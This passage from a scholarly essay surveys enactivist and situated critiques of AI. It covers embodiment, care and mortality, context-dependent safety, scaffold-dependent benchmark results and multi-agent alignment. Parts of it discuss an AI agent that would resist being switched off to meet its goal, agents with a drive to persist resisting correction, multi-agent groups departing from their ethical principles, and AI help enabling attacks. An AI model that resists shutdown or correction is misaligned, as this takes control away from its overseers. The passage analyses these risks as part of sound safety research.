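An enactivist can accept every one of these test results and still say that nothing matters to the machine. In *The Embodied Mind*, Varela, Thompson and Rosch rejected the idea that a mind mirrors a ready-made world. They argued that how a system works determines which differences in its surroundings affect it. Their simplest illustration is Bittorio, a simulated ring of cells, each on or off, surrounded by random ones and zeros. Under one rule for updating the cells, an odd number of disturbances in a row at the same spot changes the ring's pattern and an even number leaves it unchanged, although nothing about odd numbers was written into the rule.

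But Bittorio cannot starve, and odd numbers are neither good nor bad for it. Later enactivists, including Ezequiel Di Paolo, put more weight on whether things can be good or bad for a system. They call a system autonomous if its processes produce and sustain one another and so mark it off from its surroundings. This is stricter than the engineering sense, in which a car is autonomous if nobody has to drive it. An autonomous system is precarious if each of its processes would run down without the others. Sense-making is how a precarious system regulates its dealings with its surroundings according to what helps it continue and what harms it.

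The standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. It swims more or less straight for about a second, tumbles until it faces a random new direction, and sets off again. If the sugar has been getting more concentrated, it waits longer before it tumbles, so on average it moves towards the sugar. A small robot with a sugar sensor could copy all of this. For an enactivist, though, sugar is good for the bacterium because its metabolism uses sugar to build its membrane and other parts, and without food it soon dies. A poison is bad for it because it damages the same parts. The robot doesn't need sugar to keep existing, so on this view, whether it finds any matters only to its owner.

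On this view, things can go well or badly for a system only if it has something to lose, and it has something to lose only if it must keep itself in existence. Language models don't have to do this, so nothing goes well or badly for them, and what they write means something only to the people who read it.

Barandiaran and Almendros turn these ideas into three conditions for agency. An agent must produce or at least sustain itself (individuality), its standards of success must come from what it needs to continue (normativity), and it must be the source of what it does (interactional asymmetry). A patient whom a nurse turns over in bed does not meet the third condition, because the movement is not the patient's action, even if it is exactly what the patient needs. Barandiaran and Almendros also apply these conditions beyond metabolism. A person's habits sustain one another through use, and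 someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher acts on standards that go well beyond staying alive.

They argue that ChatGPT fails on individuality because people build and maintain it. It is even unclear whether the agent would be the prompt, the network that transforms it, or the hardware, which runs the same way whatever the network is doing. ChatGPT fails on normativity because engineers chose the measure of error that its training reduces, and nothing happens to it when it does badly. They think it partly meets the asymmetry criterion. It does nothing until someone prompts it, but each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, and with added memory and tools it can direct itself to some extent. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs.

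Some of their evidence supports the verdict only weakly. They say that a language model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it, and take this as a sign that it has no standards of its own. Yet they also describe reasoning models, which are often built to plan and to review their own output. An enactivist can consistently reply that checking an answer is different from caring whether it is right, but then the failure to notice mistakes was never the real evidence. The verdict rests on what the system is made to do and who keeps it running.

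Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, apply enactivism to language. They think that claims about the linguistic abilities of language models depend on two unfounded assumptions: that a language is a complete thing which a model could capture, and that data could contain all of it. In their view, language is something people do together, with their bodies and with something at stake. One of their examples is algospeak, the substitute vocabulary people invent to get past automatic moderation on social media. Someone who expects a filter to remove a post about suicide may write "unalive" instead. When filters start removing that word too, people need a new one. A model can learn "unalive" from later text, and could probably coin a replacement on request, but it had no message that it needed to get through. Birhane and McGann conclude that current models are not linguistic agents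 as humans are, which is compatible with the models writing perfectly good sentences.

Enactivists use demanding definitions of understanding and agency, and they deny that language models have either in those senses much more clearly than they deny that the models are capable. Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT a library that talks, and describe such systems as "(collective) intelligence without agency". The enactivist view also limits moral concern, because if nothing can go badly for a language model, nobody wrongs it by switching it off.

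### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan agree with the critics that an intelligent agent's symbols need grounding, meaning a consistent connection to things outside the symbols, but they deny that the agent needs a body to get it. They define intelligence as having four properties and consider what each one requires.

- Motivation requires a ranking of some states as better than others. Symbols alone do not supply one, but something outside them can, such as people's ratings of a model's answers.
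- Prediction does not even require grounding, because language models predict text very well from statistical patterns.
- An understanding of cause and effect requires acting and observing what changes. A program that uses software tools can do this.
- Learning from experience requires a way to value states and a way to reach better ones. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at superhuman level by trial and error, in worlds that consist of a board.

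They imagine a software agent told to make a certain amount of money by a deadline. It looks for work online, sells code fixes and small programs, compares what each line of business earns, and does more of whatever pays best. A human helper transfers money and gets past checks for bots, but only on the agent's instructions.

Ma and Narayanan answer enactivism by arguing that survival is just one difficult, long-term goal in a changing world. In their view, organisms needed intelligence because survival is so difficult, and a hard enough goal in a rich enough digital environment could take its place. An enactivist will object that the example assumes the point at issue, since somebody else chose the agent's goal and the agent loses nothing if it misses the deadline. Ma and Narayanan do not dispute this. They say that an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent,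 and they classify emotion and the ability to create new goals as features of human intelligence in particular. The two sides could therefore agree about everything the money-making agent does and still disagree about whether the money matters to it.

Even on meaning, the example of the bacterium supports only what Chalmers would call a weak thesis, that some meanings require a living body. Sugar is good for the bacterium because the bacterium eats, but that doesn't show that the thought "seven is prime" requires a metabolism.

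### Why a robot body may not help

Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) argue in *Glamour muscles* that having a body is different from being embodied, so putting a language model into a robot would not answer the critics' objection. A robot can influence what it senses next by moving an arm, but its designers have already fixed what it can sense and do. A robot with light sensors will not turn them into smoke detectors, however useful smoke detectors would be. Living things have repeatedly made changes of this kind by growing new structures that then helped keep them alive.

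Beaulieu and Kriegman point out that a phone doesn't care whether anyone charges it. Someone could program it to send increasingly desperate messages as its battery runs down, but if it "dies" today, it will work tomorrow once recharged. To care, a system has to act against its own disintegration, and its activity has to be able to change what it is. Being able to fall apart is not enough, since soufflés and whirlpools can do that.

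They describe a rare machine that approaches this, built by the cyberneticist Gordon Pask. He grew metal circuits in a chemical solution and supplied energy for further growth only where a circuit's output showed some sensitivity to sound. The circuits developed structures that detected vibration, although nobody had designed a sensor. Beaulieu and Kriegman think this kind of open-ended reshaping under threat is what matters, and a robot may lack it entirely. They conclude that, under the right conditions, a program that cannot move through physical space might be more embodied than a walking, talking robot.

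This supports the enactivist against the robot engineer, but it also weakens any claim that the body must be biological. If the threat and the reshaping are what matter, an artificial system could undergo both. We would then have to ask whether it is acceptable to make its survival depend on its usefulness to us. Beaulieu and Kriegman allow that people might find this unpalatable if such machines deserved moral consideration.

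### Feeling and decision

The argument from care has a background in medicine. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. One patient, whom he called Elliot, had a brain tumour and some damaged tissue removed. Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence and memory, and he could describe the likely consequences of different choices. But he lost his job, put his savings into bad ventures and went bankrupt, and he recounted all this without any sign of distress. Another patient spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible dates for an appointment. When Damasio suggested the second date, the patient agreed at once.

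Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out badly, the brain links that kind of choice with the unpleasant bodily state that followed. When a similar option comes up later, a trace of that feeling returns and marks the option as bad before careful reasoning begins, so only a few options are left to reason about. On this account, Elliot's intellect was intact, but he had lost the markers and had to treat every option as equally worth considering. If Damasio is right, feeling helps explain how people know what is relevant, which was Dreyfus's question.

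Damasio and his colleagues tested the idea with a card game in which players draw from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card, but after penalties the player loses $250 over ten cards. The other two pay only $50 a card, but their penalties are smaller, so the player gains $250. After some losses, healthy players began to sweat slightly before they reached for a bad deck, and they came to prefer the good ones. The patients didn't sweat in advance and kept choosing the bad decks. Tiago Maia and James McClelland later found that healthy players often know which decks are better by the time they start to choose them, so they may not need a bodily hunch.

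The patients are striking evidence that human reasoning depends on feeling. They are less helpful on whether a decision-maker needs a body, because they all had bodies and had lost a connection inside the brain. Damasio allowed that the brain can sometimes skip the body and produce the feeling as if the body had reacted. A Go program, which has no body, also narrows its options with a quick estimate of which positions look promising. His hypothesis therefore leaves open whether a machine without a body could decide well. It gives more reason to ask where a machine's estimates of good and bad come from, and whether they include other people's welfare.

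### Mortality as a condition of care

Damasio later addressed that question directly with Christov-Moore, Juliani and other colleagues in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025). They argue that care for others can grow out of the need to keep oneself going. An agent whose body is part of the world can be damaged, sometimes permanently. To survive for long among dangers it cannot foresee, it should keep as many options open as possible. Other agents can open or close those options, and when agents depend on one another, cooperation usually opens more than conflict does. So a mortal agent has a reason to keep others in good condition. It may even come to treat those it can rely on as part of itself, because it never had complete control over its own body either and so cannot draw a sharp line between its body and them.

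Christov-Moore and colleagues set out a framework in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In an ordinary simulation, the agent's sensors and ways of acting stay the same whatever happens, and if it "dies" the experimenter starts another round. Christov-Moore and colleagues instead make the agent's sensors, its means of acting and its rule for choosing actions part of the environment, so events can damage them. For example, its vision could blur as its energy runs low. They define a terminal state as one that the agent cannot escape by any action and from which nobody will reset it. The agent's integrity is its ability to avoid such states, and its health is the probability that it will keep that ability over a given time. Its vulnerability is the extent to which changes to its own parts make a terminal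 state more likely.

What drives the agent is empowerment, its influence over its own future. The usual formula is

E = max I(A; S′)

where A is the agent's action, S′ is the state that results, and I measures in bits how much the action determines the state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices among its actions. If four actions reliably lead to four different states, E = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If damage leaves only two distinct outcomes, E falls to 1 bit. In a terminal state every action has the same result, so E = log₂ 1 = 0. An agent that maximises empowerment will therefore avoid death even if nobody has programmed a penalty for dying.

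Christov-Moore and colleagues did not test the framework themselves. They describe how to build suitable simulations and cite related results from other researchers. In one of these, an agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a simulated pet could move about more. Nobody had given the agent a goal of helping, but the experimenters had included the pet's states among those it took into account.

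Another result they cite bears more directly on care, and it counts against the stronger version of their claim. Researchers simulated pairs of agents that both had to keep their bodily states in balance to survive. Agents that could only observe a partner's condition did not help, but they did when the researchers made the partner's need part of the agent's own drive. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that two agents each need an energy level of 10, and that each acts to reduce its drive, which is the square of its distance from 10. One is at 8 and the other at 2. If the first gives away two units, its own drive rises from 4 to 16, so it keeps its food even if it can see that its partner is starving. If the partner's drive counts as well, the total falls from 4 + 64 = 68 to 16 + 36 = 52, and the first agent shares. Both agents are mortal in both versions, so the sharing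 comes from the extra term, which a designer had to add.

A mortal agent might still help others because it needs them. Christov-Moore and colleagues rely on this when they say that cooperation benefits sufficiently interdependent agents. Bostrom's pi-calculating AI was also friendly as long as people were useful to it. An agent that became powerful enough to manage without us would lose this reason to care, and people who worry about advanced AI are worried about that kind of agent. Humans are all vulnerable and mortal, yet they have not reliably been kind to people they did not need.

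The framework also doesn't require a living body, or even a physical one. Christov-Moore and colleagues propose studying it in simulation, and say that by their definition ordinary simulated learners are already slightly embodied. If their argument works, care depends on vulnerability and irreversible loss, and a program could have both. They also expect mortal agents to adapt better to new circumstances, which is a claim about capability. Their main concern, though, is whether anyone could trust a capable agent that had nothing to lose.

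### Danger without agency

Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish an action, whose purpose comes from the agent, from an operation, a sequence of events that somebody else can describe as leading to some end. Machines carry out operations, so a guided missile never acts by this standard, though it is still dangerous. Language models can carry out a very wide range of operations because so much of the world now runs on written commands. They can order goods, run programs and instruct other systems by producing text.

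Some of the resulting danger comes from ordinary error. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine an automated cook that is 98% accurate and still leaves a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step has a 98% chance of going right and one mistake ruins the whole task, a fifty-step task has only about a 36% chance of success (0.98⁵⁰). A person in the conversation can catch mistakes, but nobody is there to catch them when the system works alone.

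An agent doesn't have to be alive to behave in dangerous ways that look deliberate, either. Suppose Ma and Narayanan's money-making agent chooses whichever step it predicts will earn the most by the deadline, and it predicts it will earn nothing if someone switches it off. It will then prefer steps that keep it running. This is Bostrom's instrumental convergence again, and it requires accurate prediction and a way of ranking outcomes, but no metabolism, precariousness or fear. Enactivists may be right that the agent has no stake in its own survival, but it could still resist being switched off.

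Enactivists could make the bolder claim that a system with nothing to lose will be less persistent or less inventive than a living one. Beaulieu and Kriegman come close when they say that no language model will commit itself to anything other than language unless an expert modifies it. That would limit capability, and experiments could test it. But the limit is weaker than it sounds, because the commands that transfer money and operate machinery are also language.

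In practice, denying that a model is an agent leaves responsibility with people. Birhane and McGann accept that models can do harm without being agents, and Barandiaran and Almendros object that calling them agents misplaces our own agency and responsibility.

These critics of disembodied AI disagree about whether anyone should build the alternative. Barandiaran and Almendros think that an artificial agent with norms of its own would be the most powerful kind of assistant and also the most dangerous, because it could revolt. They suggest that language models may lack such norms by design, as a safety feature. Christov-Moore and colleagues admit that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but think that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be the greater danger. Nobody has yet built the kind of agent they have in mind. In the simulations they cite,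 the need to survive did not produce care by itself. An engineer who started with that need would therefore give the machine a reason to resist being switched off, and would still have to add care separately.

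## The case that ability and safety depend on the situation of use

Dreyfus and the enactivists looked for something that machines lack, such as needs or a living body. Other researchers study what a person or a program relies on in its surroundings, and they argue that those surroundings are part of the ability. This argument doesn't depend on anything being alive, because people with healthy bodies also rely on instruments, colleagues and the layout of a room. Engineers and social scientists make a similar argument about safety.

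### People at work

In the early 1980s, Xerox heard that users of one of its photocopiers found it too complicated. This puzzled the designers, because even an advanced photocopier is a fairly simple machine. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the company's research centre in Palo Alto, watched people use it in offices for about twenty hours. Both she and the users were confused, so she decided she needed video recordings. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) analysed recordings of people using a version of the copier with an "expert help system", a computer intended as an artificially intelligent guide. In *On rereading*, Duguid (2013) calls the book she based on this work a landmark in the history of challenges to AI.

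The help system showed its instructions one display at a time. The last instruction on each display asked for an action the machine could detect, such as closing a cover, and doing it brought up the next display. The system started from the final step, checked whether the conditions for that step held, and worked backwards until it found what was missing, so it could skip steps that were already done. If a document was still in place from the previous job, the user would not see the instruction to insert one.

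Suchman argues that this design both succeeded and failed because the machine responded to only a few detectable events. A user told to lay a page face down and close the cover might lay it face up. The machine would detect the closed cover and show the next display, which she would take as confirmation that she had done everything correctly. A person beside her would notice the mistake. Suchman cites a study of people explaining how to assemble a toy water pump. Face to face, they began with very brief descriptions, watched what the learner did, and added detail where needed. On the telephone, they listened for signs of trouble instead of watching.

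Cognitive scientists at the time usually explained intelligent action as carrying out a plan. Suchman thinks a plan is more like a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can see it. A plan can likewise be vague because the person following it can see what is going on. She contrasts European navigators, who chart a course and correct any departure from it, with navigators from Truk, in the Pacific, who know where they are going but have no charted course and steer by the wind, the stars and the sound of water against the boat. She thinks all action is basically like that of the navigators from Truk, even when people have plans. Her view, known as situated action, is that acting competently depends on continuously using the circumstances at hand, not only on a prior plan.

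Some of a machine's apparent ability can also come from how users interpret its answers. Suchman recounts an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students put yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to a counsellor in another room. The counsellor answered at random, but the students still found coherent advice in the answers. When two answers conflicted, they assumed the counsellor had learned more in between or had some deeper reason. A user's impression that a conversation went well is therefore weak evidence that the system understood anything.

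Language models have overcome much of the copier's rigidity. They can ask what the user sees and respond to questions nobody anticipated. But a model that receives only what people type still can't detect that the page is lying the wrong way up unless someone thinks to mention it.

In *Cognition in the Wild*, the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins (1995) found that even an expert's skill may be only part of an ability. He studied navigation on a US Navy ship. Near land, the crew has to work out the ship's position every few minutes. Sailors on each side of the bridge sight landmarks and report their directions, another writes the numbers down, and another draws each direction as a line on a chart. The ship is where the lines cross. Part of the crew's ability comes from the chart, which lets them draw lines instead of doing trigonometry.

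When the main compass failed on one ship, the crew had to correct every direction by hand. After many attempts, they settled into an efficient division of the arithmetic that nobody had designed. Hutchins later suggested in *Robust Embodied Navigation* that such teams cope with disturbances partly because of how navigators use their bodies. In this account, the body is one resource among several, which is a smaller role than enactivists give it.

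Giving each sailor a written exam wouldn't measure how well this crew finds its position. The exam might still be worth giving, since a sailor who misreads numbers will spoil the result in any crew. Hutchins's work shows that a crew's ability is more than a list of individual abilities, but not that individual abilities are unreal or not worth testing.

Philip Agre (1997) explained why researchers inside AI found such points hard to see. His memoir of his graduate studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) describes how the field used the word "planning" in two senses at once. It was a technical term for building and then executing a data structure much like a computer program, but it was also an everyday word for any purposeful action. Someone who denied that people get through the day by executing such structures therefore seemed to be denying that people think about what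 they do.

The problems researchers chose made this confusion harder to notice. Early programs proved theorems and solved puzzles. A description of such a problem can include everything that affects the answer, but a description of a kitchen always leaves something out. Agre filled notebooks with episodes from his own life, including one about cutlery that kept slipping into the waste disposal while he washed up. He and another student, David Chapman, later wrote a program that played a video game without a full model of the board. The program tracked things by their role in what it was doing, such as the block it was pushing.

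That program did not lead to a general alternative to planning, and Masís (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, thinks Agre's lasting achievement was to make researchers examine the assumptions behind their technical work. His point about puzzles applies to many AI tests. A developer might call a high score on a written medical exam "medical reasoning", but in everyday use that phrase also covers finding out what a frightened patient has not said, which the exam does not measure.

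### Accidents without broken parts

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, made a similar argument about accidents in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). One of her examples is a computer-controlled chemical reactor. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should leave all its controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day a sensor reported that a gearbox was low on oil, and the computer followed this rule. But it had just added catalyst to the reactor and was only beginning to increase the cooling water, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

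The computer and its program had worked as specified. Leveson concludes that reliability is a property of parts and safety is a property of whole systems, and that having one does not guarantee the other. She treats safety as a problem of control. The person or machine controlling a process needs an accurate picture of its current state, and many accidents happen when that picture is wrong or incomplete. On this view, an action can be dangerous because it comes too late or stops too soon, and failing to act can also be dangerous. Leaving the valves alone was safe most of the time but disastrous a few seconds after the catalyst went in, so nobody could have classified the command as safe or unsafe without knowing what the reactor was doing.

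Her remedy is to identify what must never happen in the plant as a whole, such as catalyst going in without enough cooling water, and then make sure something prevents it. Engineers therefore have to study the plant as well as the program. The parts still matter, since a stuck valve can also cause an explosion.

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) discusses systems that include people and institutions as well as machinery. Programmers rely on abstraction, which means treating a component as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. The paper argues that fairness depends on some of what they ignore. It names five errors, or traps, and a court that uses software to score how likely defendants are to reoffend can illustrate all of them.

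- The framing trap is to draw the boundary of the system too tightly. The developers check that the scores are equally accurate for different groups, but a judge may follow high scores for one group and disregard them for another.
- The portability trap is to assume that what works in one place will work in another. A score that developers fitted to one city's arrest records may mislead a rural court where the police make arrests for different things.
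- The formalism trap is to suppose that a formula can capture the whole meaning of a word like "fair". A defendant may object that she had no chance to challenge her score, whatever its error rate.
- The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a tool changes the people around it. Judges who see a number for the risk of reoffending may start to give that risk more weight and rehabilitation less.
- The solutionism trap is to assume that the answer must be technology. Help with housing might prevent more crime than a better score.

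The ripple effect complicates the notation B = f(M, S, C), because the deployment context C changes while the system operates. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives the example of software that decides where to send police. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two districts have the same amount of crime, but the first starts with six recorded crimes and the second with five. Each day the software sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded crimes, and the patrol records one more. After thirty days, the records show 36 crimes in the first district and 5 in the second. Every record is accurate, and the software has always followed its rule. A test on the first day's data could not have revealed the problem unless the testers also modelled how the patrols would affect the data.

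This doesn't mean that every feature of a setting matters. Designers would never finish if they had to consider everything around a tool before saying anything about it. Selbst and colleagues list places to look, but someone still has to find out which of them affect a given system.

### Is safety a property of a model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this way of thinking to language models in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, which is mainly about misuse. Their leading example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and that the recipient should click to see the details. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model isn't given when it writes the email.

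Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests for an email like this, and ten come from fraudsters. If nothing in the requests distinguishes the fraudsters, the model can't treat them differently. Refusing every request blocks ten frauds and 990 honest emails. Refusing half at random blocks about five frauds and 495 honest emails. Training the model to have better values doesn't help, because it lacks the information to tell the requests apart. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, such as in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

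They also recommend monitoring accounts for patterns of misuse. An analyst who reviews hundreds of queries from one customer has far more evidence than a model judging a single query.

The argument is strongest when the harmful and harmless requests are identical, but they often differ. A fraudster who asks for a copy of a bank's login page gives the model a good clue, and a software agent that both writes the email and builds the page can see all the evidence. A careful fraudster can divide the work between separate conversations, but that takes effort and some skill. How much a model can do to prevent misuse therefore depends partly on how much of the task it takes on.

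Narayanan and Kapoor make a weaker case about biological weapons. They say the relevant information was already on the internet, the hard parts are things like obtaining materials and growing cells, and most of a terrorist's questions would be ordinary biology questions. This supports the claim that refusals are a blunt defence. But how much a model helps with the hard parts depends on how capable it is. Großmann describes a small group of hackers who would give up when they met unfamiliar software, until an AI system explained it to them in answers that were each acceptable on their own. If a more capable model enables an attack that a less capable one would not, M affects safety even though the model cannot recognise the attacker.

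They allow a few exceptions. Some content, such as sexual images of children, is wrong to produce however it is used, so a model can safely refuse without knowing the context. They first put non-consensual intimate images in the same category, then withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person consented. A developer may still decide that a model should refuse all nude images, judging that the world can do without them more easily than it can do without email. The model can follow that rule without knowing whether anyone consented.

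Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that it makes sense to put some safety measures in the model and others in the surrounding system or the deployment context, and that general statements ruling out either are unhelpful. The disagreement is milder than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that aligning models is not useless. The two sides are also partly answering different questions. O'Keefe asks where to intervene, and changing the model is often efficient because the change reaches every product that uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what anyone can conclude about safety from the model alone. Similarly, a car maker can have good reason to improve the brakes of every car, even though the brakes alone can't show whether a particular journey will be safe.

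### One model in two clinics

Vishwarupe and colleagues state the question about inference precisely and apply it to alignment in general, not only to misuse. They imagine two clinics that use the same model to help with medical decisions. The first passes each question straight to the model and returns its first answer. The second adds a scaffold that makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. When someone asks about a drug interaction, the first system answers the question as asked, while the second gives no recommendation until it has the missing facts.

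The clinics' systems use the same model M with different scaffolds, S₁ and S₂, and they behave differently, so f(M, S₁, C) ≠ f(M, S₂, C). Any measurement that depends on M alone must give the same result for both systems, so no one can use it to predict which behaviour to expect. In statistical terms, M does not identify B. This holds unless S and C stay fixed or don't affect B.

This argument is valid but shows little by itself. It would hold even if the second scaffold made every model safer by the same amount, in which case a hospital could still choose between models from their test scores alone. Also, nobody tests M alone, because a model needs some prompt to produce anything. It is more useful to ask how well results under the test's scaffold predict results under the clinic's, which depends on whether changing the scaffold affects some models more than others.

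Vishwarupe and colleagues first looked at what existing tests measure. They took ten well-known benchmarks and one benchmark for AI judges, and later added five more. Two trained coders from outside the research team gave each benchmark 0, 1 or 2 on eight dimensions, according to whether it scores how well a system:

- clarifies unclear requests
- lets the user steer how it works
- helps the user check the answer
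- keeps track of earlier parts of a conversation
- builds a shared understanding with the user
- shares the work of correcting misunderstandings
- adapts to the individual user
- works within realistic rules and oversight

All 16 benchmarks scored 0 on helping the user check the answer. Fifteen also scored 0 on letting the user steer, and the other, a test of agents that follow company policies, scored 1. The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. Using data from real people did not guarantee better coverage. Chatbot Arena, where people chat with models and compare their replies, earned 4 points in total, while Arena-Hard, which uses prompts filtered from Chatbot Arena, earned 1.

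A low score does not mean that a benchmark is bad. TruthfulQA scored 0 on all eight dimensions but may still be a good test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The dimensions come mostly from research on how people interact with computers, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that someone with different interests would choose other dimensions and find other gaps. They also accept that showing that something is unmeasured doesn't show that measuring it would matter.

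They tested this in a small experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Each model answered 15 medical, legal and technical prompts under four scaffolds, or sets of standing instructions, for a total of 60 transcripts per model and 180 in all. One scaffold was plain, one told the model to clarify the request first, one told it to propose a plan and wait for confirmation, and one told it to help the user verify the answer. Twelve of the 15 prompts left out something important. The other three were complete, to check whether models would ask for clarification even when they didn't need it.

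Two coders scored the transcripts on three of the eight dimensions without knowing which scaffold had produced each one. When they disagreed, the lower score counted. Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate verification support with the example of someone who takes a blood pressure drug and asks whether potassium supplements are safe. A reply with full marks includes a statement of confidence, an explicit assumption that the person's kidneys are healthy, and a suggestion of a blood test that would settle the matter. The mean scores for verification support on the incomplete prompts, out of 2, were as follows.

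| Model | Plain | Clarify first | Plan and confirm | Help verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The instruction to help the user verify raised Claude's score by 1.58 points and did not change GPT-4o's, an interaction of 1.58 points. The top-ranked model also changed, from Llama with the plain scaffold to Claude with the verification scaffold, much as the order of the two tax models reversed between the exam and the helpline.

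Each average in the table comes from only twelve transcripts. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested whether the scaffold affected each model separately, but did not report a direct test of whether the effect differed between models. These limits hardly matter for Claude and GPT-4o, because with the verification scaffold all twelve of Claude's answers got full marks, 24 points in total, while GPT-4o's twelve got about 4. Llama's decline is less certain, because differences between scaffolds as large as Llama's would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

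Other details make it harder to say why the models differed. GPT-4o ran with its randomness set to zero, while the other two used their default settings. GPT-4o is also about two years older than Claude Opus 4.7. If newer models generally follow such instructions better, this interaction may shrink as old models go out of use. GPT-4o's score stayed at 0.33 out of 2, so "unresponsive" describes it better than "saturated", the term Vishwarupe and colleagues use. Their potassium example, which they present as an illustration and not as data, shows GPT-4o giving a reply with full marks, so the model may sometimes do what it rarely did in the experiment.

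They also claim that Claude offers verification support whether or not the user needs it, because its average score across all four scaffolds was 0.75 on the complete prompts and 0.79 on the incomplete ones. But the verification scaffold alone accounts for most of the incomplete-prompt average. The same may be true of the complete-prompt average, since a score of 2.00 with that scaffold and 0.33 with each of the others would also average about 0.75. The figures are at least as consistent with a model that follows its instructions as with one that offers verification support out of habit.

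The experiment gives good evidence that a scaffold can help one model a great deal and another not at all. It doesn't show whether the answers would improve anyone's decisions, because nobody used them. It also barely varied C, since only the subject of the questions changed. Supporting a claim about real clinics would require a study with real clinicians, patients and rules.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that developers report a profile instead of a single score. The profile would give the score X that model M achieved with scaffold S in context C on certain dimensions, and mark everything else as not measured. They add that evidence from a simpler test sets only an upper limit on what a deployed system will achieve. This contradicts their own results, in which Claude scored 0.42 with the plain scaffold and 2.00 with a better one, so a simpler test may underestimate a deployed system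 as well as overestimate it.

A model whose behavior depends on its scaffold still has properties of its own. Sugar dissolves in water and not in oil, and chemists describe both facts as properties of sugar. Similarly, becoming easy to check when told to is a property of Claude Opus 4.7, and testers can measure it by trying several scaffolds. But they can't replace the pattern with one number and expect it to hold everywhere.

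The target of alignment can depend on the context too. *Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes behaviour that people want everywhere, such as not stealing, from behaviour that suits a particular place or role, such as getting a manager's approval before booking a flight. It also distinguishes alignment for one person, a small group, a community and everybody. Its example is a hypothetical AI system for mental health counselling, which might stress openness and individual therapy in the United States and involve the family more in China. These are broad generalisations about two large countries, but identical advice could still fit what one client wants and not what another wants. A model that behaves the same way everywhere could therefore be better aligned in one place than another. Rules that apply everywhere are easier to train into a model in advance,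 while Varshney and colleagues expect local ones to need adjustment at the time of use.

### Aligned parts and aligned wholes

Großmann argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of systems may behave badly even if developers solve all these problems for each system and each does what its user wants in the place where it works.

For example, suppose a clinic has ten free appointments, and five patients each ask an AI assistant to get them a convenient one. Each assistant tries to reserve three so that its patient can choose. The first three assistants take nine appointments, the fourth gets the last one, and the fifth gets none, although there were enough for every patient to have two. Each assistant tried to do what its own patient wanted, but pursuing the five goals separately produced a bad result for the clinic.

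Großmann cites several experiments with groups of AI agents. In one, pressure to conform could move a whole group to the opposite of its default position. In another, which used models trained to follow the written principles for Anthropic's Claude, organisations of several agents met business goals better than single agents did, but their solutions followed the ethical principles less well. In a third, agents shared a cooperative goal, but private messages could lead some of them to pursue conflicting goals. In a fourth, changing the order in which agents interacted could change the group's decision even when the models and prompts stayed the same.

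He admits that these studies define alignment differently and that none of them shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. A critic could therefore say that the groups only exposed faults already in their members. That objection makes little practical difference, because tests of single agents will miss a fault that appears only in a group, whether we say it belongs to the agent or to the group.

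Großmann argues that aligning the group as a whole would not remove the difficulty, because it returns when that group deals with other groups, institutions and the public. He concludes that people have to establish alignment again at each level, and recommends continuing to monitor systems after deployment instead of certifying them once.

Aligning a single model can still be worthwhile, and Großmann calls alignment an important form of risk control. Builders test bricks even though a house made of good bricks can still be unsafe. Better alignment could also directly prevent many harms that involve only one system and one person, such as an assistant giving somebody dangerous medical advice.

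The appointment example raises the possibility that aligning each assistant better could make the outcome worse for the group. An assistant more devoted to its own patient might reserve four appointments instead of three. Whether aligning a single model helps the group depends on what developers align it to. Aligning it only to its own user's wishes can increase competition. If the target also includes leaving enough for other people, each assistant would reserve one appointment, though they might still need a shared rule about who chooses first.

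The experiments that Großmann describes mostly change how agents are organised, or compare groups with single agents. To find out how much the alignment of each model contributes, researchers would have to keep the organisation the same, replace its models with better aligned ones, and see whether the group behaves better.

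## The case that values in AI reflect the social position of its developers and users

Before developers can align an AI system, someone has to choose what to align it with, and that person has a particular job, nationality and native language. Critics from feminist philosophy and the social study of technology argue that the values in AI systems therefore reflect the social position of the people who define those values. They reject the claim that people can specify values without taking anyone's standpoint. Because the argument concerns people's bodies rather than the AI's, it would apply equally to a chatbot and a living machine.

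### Seeing from somewhere

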